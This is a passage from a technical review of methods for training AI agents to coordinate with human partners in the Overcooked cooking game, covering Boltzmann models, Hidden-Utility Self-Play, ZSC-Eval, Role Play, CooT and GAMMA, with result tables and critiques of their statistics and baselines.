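None of the agents played with real people. Laidlaw and Dragan relied on the 2019 finding that agents' scores with a human proxy correlate well with their scores with people. But in that study, the clone-trained agent's advantage shrank when the partners were human, and the same could happen here.

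The comparison also doesn't show why the agent improved. Training with the policy distribution exposes an agent to an unlimited number of different partners, whereas training with Boltzmann rationality exposes it to only one. FCP provides different partners without any theory of human error, but Laidlaw and Dragan didn't include it, so we can't tell whether their assumption about people helped or whether any varied set of reasonably skilled partners would have worked as well.

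Agents with memory scored about the same as agents without it, although memory should have been a clear advantage because the model is built on the idea that past actions reveal future ones. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect this is because agents with memory are hard to train. PPO failed when it had to learn what to remember and how to act at the same time, so they took a network already trained to predict players and fed its internal memory to the agent as an extra input. This made training more stable but didn't raise the scores.

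Another possible explanation is the choice of test partner. The proxy is a single clone that blends its players' habits, so an agent that had learned to spot an individual's habits would find few in the proxy.

More recent evidence suggests that prediction can help with human partners. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tested an agent that predicts its partner's behavior and acts accordingly. For example, if a soup is ready and the person seems about to deliver it, the agent fetches onions for the next one. With human partners, this agent had the highest average score in all five kitchens tested. A version that used the predictions less directly came second, and one without predictions came last, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. The agent follows readable rules derived from a language model's reasoning,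 so the result doesn't confirm the policy distribution, but it does suggest that the failure of memory in the 2022 test may be less general than it seemed.

### Later work and other accounts of human error

The Boltzmann policy distribution seems to have had little direct use since 2022. No published study appears to have trained an agent with it and then tested that agent with people. Laidlaw moved to models that use recordings. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help someone build a house in Minecraft when only the person knows the plan. The eight human models they compared did not include the policy distribution.

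| Human model | Prediction loss, person building alone | Share of the house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO agent, approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Best clone | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL with that clone as anchor | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The game has over 20,000 possible actions, so guessing uniformly among them would give a loss of about 10. The approximately Boltzmann-rational model had a higher loss because it often gave almost no probability to the actions people took. It also built much faster than people did. The clone predicted actions well but built too slowly, apparently because small errors added up. The piKL models came closest to human behavior overall and generally produced the best assistants. Human participants rated an assistant trained with the piKL model in the table 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, compared with 4.0 for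 an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation.

All this took only 18 recorded building sessions with five people. If so few recordings can correct a reward-based model, there is less reason to avoid human data altogether. But the study supports the idea that people are consistent. Clones with memory of earlier actions predicted people better than clones given only the current state, and Laidlaw and colleagues note that memory lets one network represent players with different levels of skill.

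*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes a smaller change to Boltzmann rationality by letting $\beta$ depend on the state, so that a person can be reliable in easy situations and erratic in hard ones. Errors still depend only on the current state, so the model can't learn a person's habits from their past actions.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need to know the exact value of every action, which is unrealistic given the limits of human reasoning. This deeper objection also applies to the policy distribution, which makes a policy common or rare according to its true score, regardless of how hard the policy is to think of. In Counter Circuit, the model would make passing onions over the counter the more likely habit because it scores higher, even though some people never think of it.

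Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, address this by assuming each person can do only a limited amount of planning. In their maze example, someone who prefers a distant goal goes to a nearer one when the path to the distant goal is hard to find. Their method estimates how many steps ahead a person plans from that person's behavior. For simulated maze players who planned between 1 and 20 steps ahead, it predicted 44% of actions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. A large gap was expected because the simulated players were built to fit the theory, but the method also matched or beat Boltzmann models on human chess moves and on how people describe colors to each other. *More Than Irrational* (2025) instead attributes consistent mistakes to limited memory. A person in Overcooked who forgets how many onions are in a pot might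 keep bringing a fourth, which is sensible given what they remember.

These theories explain why a mistake recurs, while the policy distribution only assumes that it will. The policy distribution can therefore adapt to a habit whether the habit comes from poor planning, a bad memory or the layout of someone's keyboard, as long as it doesn't hurt performance too much. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that their model may fail for people who are far from optimal, which could include many beginners in the harder kitchens.

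The method also requires a known reward. In Overcooked, the points for soup are known, and for other tasks Laidlaw and Dragan suggest estimating a simple reward from a small amount of behavior in different environments. But a person may care about something besides the score. If someone refuses to wash dishes because they find it dull, the policy distribution can only represent this as an error that loses reward, and it assigns that error a low prior probability. Yu and colleagues instead give such a player a different reward.

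## Treating human biases as hidden rewards

Self-play never produces a partner who dislikes onions, because it rewards every player for the same soups. Yu and colleagues designed a kitchen called Distant Tomato where this limitation matters. A soup of three onions or three tomatoes is worth 20 points, and a soup that mixes the two scores nothing. Tomato soup cooks in 10 time steps instead of 20, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is still the better way to score.

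Every partner in the FCP pool trained in this kitchen settled on onion soup. Different random seeds didn't prevent this, because all the partners were solving the same game, and cooking tomatoes is a worse solution to it. The agent trained with this pool also learned only about onions. When its partner was filling a pot with tomatoes, the agent added onions and ruined the soup.

Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) fills half of the pool with simulated players whose rewards may differ from the team's score. The designer lists things that people might like or dislike doing in the kitchen, so the method needs no recorded games.

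### A game with two rewards

Yu and colleagues describe the situation as a hidden-utility game. The kitchen and its rules stay the same, but each player has its own reward. The agent maximizes the task reward $R_t$, the points for soup. The partner maximizes a hidden reward $R_w$, which the agent can't see. Let $J(\pi_a,\pi_w\mid R)$ be the expected total of reward $R$ when the agent plays $\pi_a$ and the partner plays $\pi_w$. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies $(\pi_a^*,\pi_w^*)$ that neither player can improve on by changing its own policy alone:

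$$J(\pi_a^*,\pi_w^*\mid R_t)\ge J(\pi_a',\pi_w^*\mid R_t)\ \text{ for every }\pi_a',$$
$$J(\pi_a^*,\pi_w^*\mid R_w)\ge J(\pi_a^*,\pi_w'\mid R_w)\ \text{ for every }\pi_w'.$$

Suppose the partner gets 10 hidden points for every tomato it puts in a pot and nothing for soup. It will keep bringing tomatoes whatever the agent does, so the agent earns the most by helping with tomato soup. The agent goes along because the partner won't change, not because it also prefers tomatoes. Adapting this way is right for a stubborn partner, but a person who would happily switch to onions might score more with an agent that nudged them, as Hong and colleagues' offline agent did.

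### What the theory proves

The theoretical case for HSP starts with a lemma that, for any partner policy that depends only on the current state, some hidden reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium. Yu and colleagues conclude that hidden rewards can represent any person who plays consistently and doesn't adapt.

As stated, the lemma is trivially true. If the hidden reward is zero everywhere, the partner earns the same whatever it does, so it can never gain by changing its policy. Any partner policy and the agent's best response to it are therefore in equilibrium. Because a zero reward is equally consistent with a partner who loves tomatoes, one who loves onions and one who walks into walls, it can't be used to predict how a partner will behave.

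The proof in the appendix establishes something stronger, because it uses a different objective. Each player also receives a bonus of $\alpha$ times the entropy of its action probabilities. With this bonus, a constant hidden reward makes the partner act completely at random, so any other behavior requires a reward that favors it. The proof constructs a family of such rewards. The simplest member is

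$$R_w(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi_w(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi_w$ is the policy to be reproduced. If the partner used some other policy $\pi$, its expected reward and bonus in state $s$ would add up to

$$\alpha\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi_w(a\mid s)-\alpha\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)=-\alpha D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_w(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

This is highest when the two policies agree, so copying $\pi_w$ is the partner's only best choice.

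But this reward is the policy itself in another form, with one number for every action in every state. To write it down, a designer would already have to know how the person plays. A smaller problem is that the proof covers only policies that give every action a nonzero probability, because the appendix assumes bounded rewards and an action the person never takes would have a reward of minus infinity.

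The theorem that follows concerns a whole population. For any margin $\epsilon$, there is a distribution over hidden rewards such that an agent trained with the resulting partners scores within $\epsilon$ of the best possible average with real people. The proof rounds every action probability to a multiple of $1/K$, which leaves a finite list of policies. It gives each policy on the list its own hidden reward and makes that reward as common as the people who play that way. With $|\mathcal A|$ actions and a largest reward of $R_{\max}$, the rounding costs at most

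$$\frac{4\,|\mathcal A|\,R_{\max}}{K(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For six actions, 20-point soups and $\gamma=0.99$, keeping this below the value of one soup takes $K=240{,}000$. A list this long doesn't undermine a proof of existence, but the proof also copies the distribution over rewards from the unknown $P_H$, which is a more serious limitation. The theorem therefore doesn't help anyone find good hidden rewards, and HSP's success depends on which rewards the designer chooses.

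### Rewards for kitchen events

Yu and colleagues argue that people's preferences in a kitchen mostly concern a few kinds of event, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. Their hidden rewards are weighted sums of such events:

$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2)=\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(s,a_1,a_2),$$

where $\phi_j$ records whether event $j$ has just happened and $w_j$ is the partner's liking for it. A random draw picks each weight from a short list. These are the main events and their possible weights:

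| Event | Three onion-only kitchens | Distant Tomato |
|---|---|---|
| Take an onion from the dispenser | −10, 0, 10 | −5, 0, 5 |
| Take a tomato from the dispenser | – | 0, 10, 20 |
| Take a dish from the dispenser | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Pick up a soup | −10, 0, 10 | −5, 0, 5 |
| Put an onion in a pot | −10, 0, 10 | −10, 0, 10 |
| Put a tomato in a pot | – | −10, 0, 10 |
| Ruin a soup by adding a wrong ingredient | – | 0, 10 |
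| Deliver a soup | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |
| Each point of task reward | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Distant Tomato has two more events, which concern whether an added ingredient still allows a soup that earns points.

The onion-only kitchens allow 216 different hidden rewards, including one that is zero for everything. On average, half of the partners get no reward for the team's score. In Distant Tomato, some partners are even rewarded for ruining soup. The weights there also favor tomatoes, since a partner may get up to 20 points for taking a tomato but at most 5 for taking an onion. Yu and colleagues knew which preference they wanted the agent to handle and chose weights that make it common.

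The list of events also leaves out many habits, such as using the top pot rather than the bottom one or walking clockwise rather than counterclockwise. A partner can still pick up these habits during training, but only as arbitrary conventions, as in ordinary self-play.

### From random weights to a coordination agent

HSP draws 36 sets of weights. For each set, it trains a partner on the hidden reward and a helper on the task reward, playing together for 10 million time steps. Different weights often lead to the same behavior, so HSP keeps only 18 of the 36 partners. To choose them, it counts how often each event happens in games between a partner and its helper. The distance between two partners is the sum of the differences in their counts, after dividing each count by the highest in the pool. HSP starts with a random partner and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the total distance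 within the selected group.

For example, suppose the only events are potting onions and serving soup. Partner A pots 30 onions per game and serves nothing, B pots 28 and serves one soup, and C pots 6 and serves ten. The distance from A to B is $2/30+1/10\approx0.17$, and the distance from A to C is $24/30+10/10=1.8$. If A is already in the group, C joins next.

The other 18 partners are six MEP agents at three levels of skill each, all trained to make soup for points.

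As in FCP, the coordination agent has a memory and plays each training game with a random partner from the pool. It trains for 100 million time steps. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates how many more points the team will score, and PPO uses this estimate to evaluate the agent's actions. The critic also receives the partner's identity, but the agent doesn't, so the agent can play with new partners after training.

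Filling the pool takes 42 training runs, compared with 12 for the FCP and MEP pools in the same study. Yu and colleagues describe this amount of training as a major limitation.

### Proxies and scripts

In the first test, the agents played with human proxies from the 2019 study in the three onion-only kitchens. Yu and colleagues also reimplemented FCP, MEP and TrajDiv, a method that rewards a pool's agents for producing different trajectories. All of them used pools of 36. These are the average scores over both seats:

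| Method | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier published scores | 113 | 100 | 55 |
| FCP | 243 | 161 | 94 |
| MEP | 248 | 163 | 110 |
| TrajDiv | 242 | 146 | 57 |
| HSP | 259 | 160 | 107 |

HSP leads by 11 points in Asymmetric Advantages and roughly ties with MEP in the other two kitchens. The reimplementation made a much larger difference, because if Yu and colleagues had compared HSP only with published scores, HSP would have seemed to double the score in two of the three kitchens.

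Their version of MEP has a larger pool and an agent with memory, and each update to the policy uses games with many partners instead of one. They also dropped MEP's preference for difficult partners and drew partners uniformly. In their implementation, this second change alone raised the score in Counter Circuit from 97 to 110, although it slightly lowered the score in Asymmetric Advantages.

Proxies are a poor test of HSP in any case, because a clone that averages over many players shows few strong preferences. Yu and colleagues therefore wrote scripted partners that each keep doing one or two things. In seven of the ten pairings in their main comparison, HSP clearly beat the best of the other three methods:

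| Kitchen | What the scripted partner does | Best other method | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Puts onions in pots | 334.8 | 376.8 |
| Coordination Ring | Leaves dishes on counters | 107.3 | 115.4 |
| Counter Circuit | Leaves onions on counters | 88.9 | 107.5 |
| Counter Circuit | Leaves dishes on counters | 57.2 | 78.5 |
| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in pots | 23.3 | 277.9 |
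| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in pots half the time, otherwise tries to deliver | 180.4 | 234.6 |
| Many Orders | Puts tomatoes in pots | 282.6 | 317.8 |

In the other three pairings, HSP was within 5 points of the best other method. Many Orders, a second new kitchen, has three pots and orders for onion soup, tomato soup and a mixture of one onion and two tomatoes.

On the Distant Tomato layout, with the partner that only brings tomatoes, HSP delivered about 14 soups per game and the other methods about one. Yu and colleagues compared the scripted partners' event counts with those of the partners in HSP's pool and found clear differences. Still, HSP's hidden rewards can favor putting a tomato in a pot, so the test used a kind of preference the designers had planned for.

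In Distant Tomato, agents also trained with extra rewards and penalties for how they handled tomatoes. An agent earned 10 points for fetching a tomato that a tomato-only pot still needed and 5 for adding a tomato where it belonged, and lost 15 for putting a tomato in an empty pot. These extra rewards faded only to half during training, while similar ones in the other kitchens faded to zero, so the HSP agent still had a bonus for helping with tomato soup when training ended. The other methods seem to have had the same bonuses, but their partners cooked only onions, so their agents would rarely have had a chance to earn them. The gap of more than 250 points therefore reflects both the hidden rewards and a bonus designed for the same problem, and no experiment separates their effects.

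### Which parts of the pool matter

Yu and colleagues also varied how they built HSP's pool, again with human proxies as the test partners:

| Pool | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 selected partners with hidden rewards, 18 from MEP | 259 | 160 | 107 |
| All 36 partners with hidden rewards, none from MEP | 264 | 158 | 97 |
| All 36 partners with hidden rewards, 18 from MEP | 260 | 139 | 84 |

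The MEP partners help in Counter Circuit, where both players need skill to pass onions. Yu and colleagues conclude from the last row that duplicate partners harm the agent. But an agent trained with the middle row's pool, which contains the same duplicates, scores almost as well as the full method in Coordination Ring. The harm appears only when a pool of 54 combines the duplicates with the MEP partners. Perhaps that pool was harder to learn from in the same training time, though FCP and MEP lost only a few points when their pools doubled to 72.

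Each training update also needs a large sample of games, because partners with different hidden rewards pull the agent's policy in different directions. Yu and colleagues ran 300 games in parallel. With 50 or 100, training became unstable and collapsed in three of the five kitchens.

They ran the pool comparison only with proxies, so it can't show which parts of the method help with someone who insists on tomatoes.

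### Sixty volunteers

Sixty volunteers, twelve for each kitchen, then played with all four agents. More than 90% had never played Overcooked. They began with free play, without a time limit, and ranked the agents by helpfulness. Next, they played 24 games, six with each agent, aiming for the highest score. Yu and colleagues slowed the agents to about human speed, because in earlier trials people felt uncomfortable with much faster partners and could add little to the score.

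These are the average scores from the second stage:

| Method | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | Distant Tomato | Many Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 330 | 183 | 123 | 336 | 317 |
| MEP | 327 | 188 | 136 | 328 | 321 |
| TrajDiv | 324 | 181 | 109 | 322 | 324 |
| HSP | 327 | 187 | 157 | 319 | 383 |

HSP's clearest success was in Many Orders, where it averaged 382.5 points and no other method exceeded 323.5. Scores varied by 50 to 60 points from game to game, but each agent played 72 games, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only twelve people. The HSP agent picked up 5.6 soups per game from the middle pot, and the others picked up at most 2.0. If each soup was worth 20 points, this difference accounts for the entire lead. In Counter Circuit, HSP was the only agent that both passed onions over the counter from one side and used the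 passed onions on the other.

Using every pot and passing onions are good play under the normal score, so these gains don't show that HSP accommodated anyone's bias. A partner who likes potting ingredients may fill the middle pot, which gives the agent practice with the soup there. Gessler and colleagues trace most coordination failures in Overcooked to unfamiliar states, an explanation that fits these gains at least as well as a theory of human preferences does.

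In Distant Tomato, the kitchen built to show the problem, HSP had the lowest average score of the four. The differences are small compared with the variation between games (about 60 to 80 points), but HSP showed no advantage in score. It did behave differently from the others. HSP correctly added 1.4 tomatoes per game to pots that already had some, while the others never did, and it made about half as many wrong additions (0.21 per game compared with roughly 0.4).

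HSP's lower overall average may mostly reflect what people cooked, since those who want a high score cook onions. When people cooked onions, HSP averaged 340 points and FCP 344, so the difference must come from the other games. HSP may even have encouraged people to cook tomatoes, because tomato soup worked with HSP. Yu and colleagues had warned that the score can be misleading when a person prefers a slower way to play, and they treat people's rankings as the main measure. In free play, people ranked HSP above the other agents in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where MEP came first.

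### Partners with preferences as a test

Simulated players with hidden rewards can also serve as test partners. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) turned them into a standard test and called them behavior-preferring partners. These partners also receive weighted rewards for events, but at most three events carry a weight, and every partner keeps at least a tenth of the normal reward for soup so that it has a reason not to sabotage the team. The test excludes any partner that can't get a soup delivered even with a helper trained to work with it.

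This gives up to 194 candidates per kitchen. Two partners can behave differently and still need the same response, in which case the second adds little to the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore select partners by comparing their best responses. Let $\theta_i$ be the list of event counts for the best response to partner $i$, and let $K$ be the matrix with entries $K_{ij}=\theta_i\cdot\theta_j$. They look for the group of partners with the largest determinant of $K$. For two lists of length 1, the determinant is

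$$1-(\theta_1\cdot\theta_2)^2,$$

which is 0 if the two partners call for identical behavior and 1 if their best responses have no events in common. The final test uses 20 or 30 partners, including some half-trained versions.

An agent's result with each partner is its score divided by the score of the best response to that partner. Scoring 50 points with a partner who allows at most 60 gives 0.83, while scoring 100 with one who allows at most 200 gives 0.5. A plain average of scores would put most of the weight on partners with whom it is easy to score.

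To check the test against people, Wang, Zhang and colleagues had 145 participants play with agents in two kitchens. In Counter Circuit, the test ranked five methods in the same order as the human scores did, for a rank correlation of 1.00, compared with 0.60 for human proxies. With only five methods, this difference comes from a single swap, since the proxies put MEP first and HSP third and the human scores reversed them. But the swap agrees with the earlier study, in which HSP was slightly behind MEP with proxies in Counter Circuit and clearly ahead with people. In Coordination Ring, the test and the proxies both had a correlation of 0.90, and HSP came third with people, behind MEP and FCP.

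In the full benchmark of nine kitchens and three pool sizes, HSP came first in 13 of 27 combinations and MEP in eight. Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors HSP, because its training partners are generated in almost the same way as the test partners. Testing a clone-trained agent with another clone has the same problem. In a football task with three cooperating attackers, HSP scored 0.80, TrajDiv 0.81, and FCP and MEP 0.78, so HSP's advantage may not extend to tasks outside the kitchen. All the methods also did worse, relative to the best response, with skilled test partners than with moderate ones.

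Using these partners only for testing is fairer. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* does this in a version of Overcooked where players see only part of the kitchen. Its test partners use the ZSC-Eval events, but the agent trains without any partner, saved checkpoint or reward weight from the test.

### Later methods that use hidden rewards

A pool of 18 partners can cover only a few combinations of likes and dislikes. *Role Play* (2024) replaces the fixed pool with one network that receives the preferences as an input. A role marks each event as hated, neutral or liked, and the player's reward is

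$$r+\sum_k z_kE_k,\qquad z_k\in\{-1,0,1\},$$

where $r$ is the normal reward, $E_k$ is the reward for event $k$ and $z_k$ is the attitude toward it. With ten events, one network could play 59,049 roles. Role Play earned higher rewards than HSP with scripted partners. Such partners suit both methods, since each script is close to a strong liking for one event.

HSP's partners can also be used to generate training examples. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) recorded games between each of 36 partners, 21 from HSP and 15 from MEP, and a best response to that partner. They trained a transformer to predict the best response's next action from the current state and up to five earlier games with the same partner. The transformer can therefore adapt to a partner over several games without further training, whereas HSP's memory, as originally trained, covers a single game.

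CooT averaged 68.8 points across five kitchens with unseen behavior-preferring partners, compared with 56.2 for HSP and 41.8 for MEP. Each agent played 50 games in a row with every partner, so CooT had plenty of time to use its longer memory. Wang, Chuang and colleagues also checked whether the test partners were too similar to the training partners. They found that best responses to the training partners scored poorly with the test partners, so memorizing those responses would not have been enough.

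Thirty-six people then played eight short games with each of four agents in Coordination Ring:

| Agent | Average score | Times chosen as best partner |
|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 18 |
| MEP | 53.0 | 8 |
| Clone of the best responses | 51.0 | 5 |
| HSP | 40.5 | 5 |

HSP came last here, behind even a clone that had never trained with a partner. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Wang, Chuang and colleagues list 10 million training steps and 100 parallel games for HSP's final agent, while the original used 100 million and 300. Yu and colleagues had found training unstable with 100 parallel games. But MEP had the same short training and did better. All three human studies included Coordination Ring, and HSP didn't beat MEP there in any of them. The main difficulty in that kitchen is choosing which way to walk, and HSP's event list doesn't cover direction of movement.

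Like clones, HSP's partners can't adapt to the agent. Yu and colleagues suggest the framework could extend to players who reason about each other, but leave this for later work.

Choosing the events by hand is harder to avoid. Yu and colleagues propose learning the hidden rewards automatically, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest having a language model write them. Role Play and CooT still use hand-chosen events. *TALENTS*, described in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), instead learns a range of partner strategies from recorded games between simulated agents.

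Recorded human games could help estimate how common each preference is. HSP draws its weights as if every combination on the list were equally likely, and Yu and colleagues mention human data as a possible source of better proportions. This might not take many recordings. If a fifth of people cook tomatoes by choice, one game from each of 60 people would usually give an estimate between 10% and 30%. But the games would have to come from people playing as they like, because players told to score as high as possible may not show the preferences HSP needs to model.

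## Generating many partners from a learned model

HSP requires a designer to list kitchen events by hand, and that list will miss some of the ways players differ. A generative model can instead learn those differences from recorded games and then produce new players who appear in none of them. The recordings can come from people, simulated agents or both, so this approach works with any amount of human data, including none.

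*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced GAMMA, a method of this kind. Two later methods build on it. GOAT searches the model for partners that the coordination agent handles badly, and TALENTS sorts partners into types and estimates a new partner's type during the game.

### A game in sixteen numbers

GAMMA's generator is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder maps a joint trajectory $\tau$ to a latent variable $z$ of sixteen numbers. The decoder takes $z$ and the game so far, and outputs the probability of each action the partner might take next. The networks are trained together to make the recorded actions probable. Because sixteen numbers can't store a whole game, $z$ comes to encode the features that best distinguish players, such as which way they walk, while the decoder learns what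 all the players have in common.

For each of the sixteen numbers, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread, and training draws the number from that normal distribution. The two networks maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\Big[\sum_t\log p(a_t\mid z,\tau_{<t})\Big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big),$$

where $q$ is the encoder, $p$ is the decoder and $\tau_{<t}$ is the game up to time $t$. The first term is the cloning loss with its sign reversed, for a clone that also sees $z$. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and spread 1. (Both signs flip if the formula is written as a loss to minimize.)

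The KL divergence for one number with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2)$. It is zero when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, and the number then carries no information about the game. It is 0.82 when $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, which is about the log-likelihood the decoder gains by raising the probability of a single recorded action from 40% to 91%. At $\beta=1$, a fact about the player is therefore worth encoding if it improves even a few predictions.

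Without the penalty, the encoder could give every game its own isolated point. The decoder would reproduce those games well, but a random $z$ would usually fall in a gap between them, where the decoder had no training. If the penalty is too strong, $z$ carries no information and the decoder becomes a single clone that averages over all the players, like the clones of 2019. Liang and colleagues raised $\beta$ gradually from 0 to 1, saved versions along the way, and in nearly every case chose one with an average divergence of about 32, or 2 for each number in $z$. If the codes of all the games together fill the standard normal distribution, each number in a single game's code has a standard deviation of $\sigma=e^{-2}\approx0.14$, about a seventh of the spread across all games.

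To train the generator without people, Liang and colleagues had simulated agents from a pool play with one another and recorded 100,000 games. They cut the games into pieces of 100 time steps because the networks learned better from short sequences. Each code therefore describes a quarter of a game and may miss habits that only appear over longer periods.

At the start of each training game for the coordination agent, the method draws a new $z$ from the standard normal distribution. The decoder then plays the partner with that $z$ for all 400 steps. PPO trains the agent to maximize

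$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[J(\pi_A,\pi_z)\big],$$

where $\pi_z$ is the decoded partner. The agent doesn't see $z$ and has a memory with which to infer how its partner plays. The Boltzmann policy distribution also produced one consistent player per $z$, but it learned its players from a reward, whereas GAMMA's decoder imitates recorded ones.

An FCP pool of 24 agents has only 24 fixed ways of playing, while the generator almost never produces the same partner twice. A code halfway between those of an agent that carries onions to the pot and one that passes them over the counter may produce a partner that does some of each. But such a mixture may not play sensibly, and if all the recordings come from simulated agents, there is no reason to expect the mixtures to resemble people.

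### Moving the draws toward human play

Liang and colleagues compared human and simulated games by their codes and found signs that the simulated pools didn't cover the full range of human play. Their remedy, human-adaptive sampling, needs only a few human games. The encoder converts each game $\tau_i$ into a mean code $\mu(\tau_i)$, and the method averages these codes:

$$\mu_h=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu(\tau_i).$$

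New partners then come from draws centered on $\mu_h$ instead of zero. Suppose human games average 2 on one of the sixteen numbers. With draws centered on zero, that number would be 2 or higher in only about 2% of training games, compared with half of them after recentering.

Estimating sixteen averages takes far less data than training a network, but an average describes a varied group crudely. If half the players walk clockwise and half counterclockwise, $\mu_h$ may lie between the two groups' codes and match no player. The draws would still vary enough to produce some partners of both kinds.

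Recentering also can't produce behavior that the decoder never learned. Liang and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the generator, training it further on the human games. One version adjusts only the decoder, and another adjusts both networks. The human data consisted of the 2019 recordings, which include 15 three-minute games in Counter Circuit, and 38 new one-minute games in a kitchen called Multi-strategy Counter.

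Multi-strategy Counter is based on Counter Circuit but also has tomatoes. Players can make onion soup or tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the pot, so each player has to notice which soup the other is making.

### The study with eighty people

When paired with human proxies, agents trained with GAMMA matched or beat agents trained directly with the pool in all six kitchens, with the largest gains in Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. Liang and colleagues then tested agents in these two kitchens with 80 people, about half of them new to Overcooked. Each person played one-minute games with the nine agents below, in random order. One of the simulated pools came from CoMeDi, a method that trains each new agent to score well with itself but badly with the agents already in the pool.

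| Agent | Source of its training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | FCP pool | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| FCP + GAMMA | Generator trained on FCP games | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | CoMeDi pool | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| CoMeDi + GAMMA | Generator trained on CoMeDi games | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| MEP | MEP pool | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| MEP + GAMMA | Generator trained on MEP games | 81.1 | 88.3 |
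| Clone-trained | Clone of human players | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Human data + GAMMA | Generator trained on human games alone | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Human-adaptive GAMMA | MEP generator adapted to human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The generator raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons with direct training on the same data. In the eighth, a generator trained only on human games did worse than a plain clone in Multi-strategy Counter. A few dozen games are probably too few to teach a generator both how to cook and how players differ.

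Three of the sixteen published comparisons are not statistically significant. One is GAMMA's gain over plain MEP in Counter Circuit (p = 0.64). The other two, both in Multi-strategy Counter, are the advantage of human-adaptive GAMMA over the clone-trained agent (p = 0.43) and the drop from the plain clone to the generator trained on human games (p = 0.07). Liang and colleagues didn't test whether human-adaptive GAMMA beat MEP + GAMMA, the same method without human games.

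The GAMMA paper adjusts its p-values for the number of comparisons, apparently by multiplying each one by eight, since that reproduces the published values from the averages and standard errors. The procedure it names, Holm–Bonferroni, multiplies the larger p-values by less. Applying it fully would make the drop of almost 8 points significant, with a p-value of about 0.02, so GAMMA's one failure looks a little more serious than the paper suggests.

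The paper also states that human-adaptive GAMMA beat the most competitive baselines by 60% in Counter Circuit and 43% in Multi-strategy Counter, but in its table the gains over the best agents without GAMMA are only about 20% and 9%. Those agents were MEP in the first kitchen and the clone-trained agent in the second. The 60% figure matches the comparison with CoMeDi, which came second to MEP in Counter Circuit.

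All these tests seem to treat repeated games by one person as separate observations. The paper doesn't state how many games each average includes, but the FCP agent's result in Counter Circuit gives a rough estimate. Each soup is worth 20 points, so a game can score 20 or 40 but nothing in between. Scores that average 26.2 must therefore have a standard deviation of at least 9.3, and a standard error of 0.96 then requires at least 92 games. If the standard error was calculated from whole games, some of the 80 participants must have played more than one. A more realistic standard deviation of 20 would imply over 400 games.

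One person's games tend to resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is larger than the published error estimates. The extra uncertainty hardly affects the result for FCP, whose score roughly doubled in both kitchens, but it matters for differences of 5 to 10 points.

The FCP agent was also unusually weak. In the study by Yu and colleagues, people scored 123 points with FCP in Counter Circuit and 136 with MEP, a much smaller gap than the one between 26 and 76 in the GAMMA comparison. Part of GAMMA's large improvement over FCP may therefore be due to the weak baseline. With the stronger MEP pool, GAMMA gained only 5 points in the same kitchen. The comparison didn't include HSP, which Yu and colleagues found to be the best partner there.

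Videos of the agents suggest how the generator changed their behavior. In Counter Circuit, the GAMMA agent at first placed some onions on the central counter and carried others to the pot itself. When its human partner stood below the counter and kept passing onions over it, the agent switched to picking them up and filling the pot. One baseline kept carrying onions around the left side, where the players could block each other. Another stopped working properly once an onion lay on the counter, apparently because it had never seen one there. A third did nothing until the person passed it an onion. Liang and colleagues selected these examples, so they don't show how common each behavior was. Several participants also described the agents trained with GAMMA as more logical or better coordinated.

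These improvements could come from new mixtures of strategies, as Liang and colleagues argue, or partly from the decoder's mistakes. An imitation of a pool agent is more erratic than the original, and E3T's results show that training with a noisy partner can work well. Adding random actions to the original pool would be a simple way to separate the two effects, but the study didn't test this.

### Poor recordings and overfitting

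A generator can only learn from what its recordings contain. The CoMeDi pool for Multi-strategy Counter had no agents that used tomatoes. A tomato player and an onion player can ruin each other's soup, and CoMeDi tends not to put both in the same pool. The generator therefore never learned to cook tomato soup, and the agent trained with it scored 34.7 points with people. With an MEP pool, the same method scored 88.3, so the choice of pool mattered more than the use of a generator.

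Human recordings bring a different problem. In an earlier round of tests with people, Liang and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning a generator that had first trained on FCP games:

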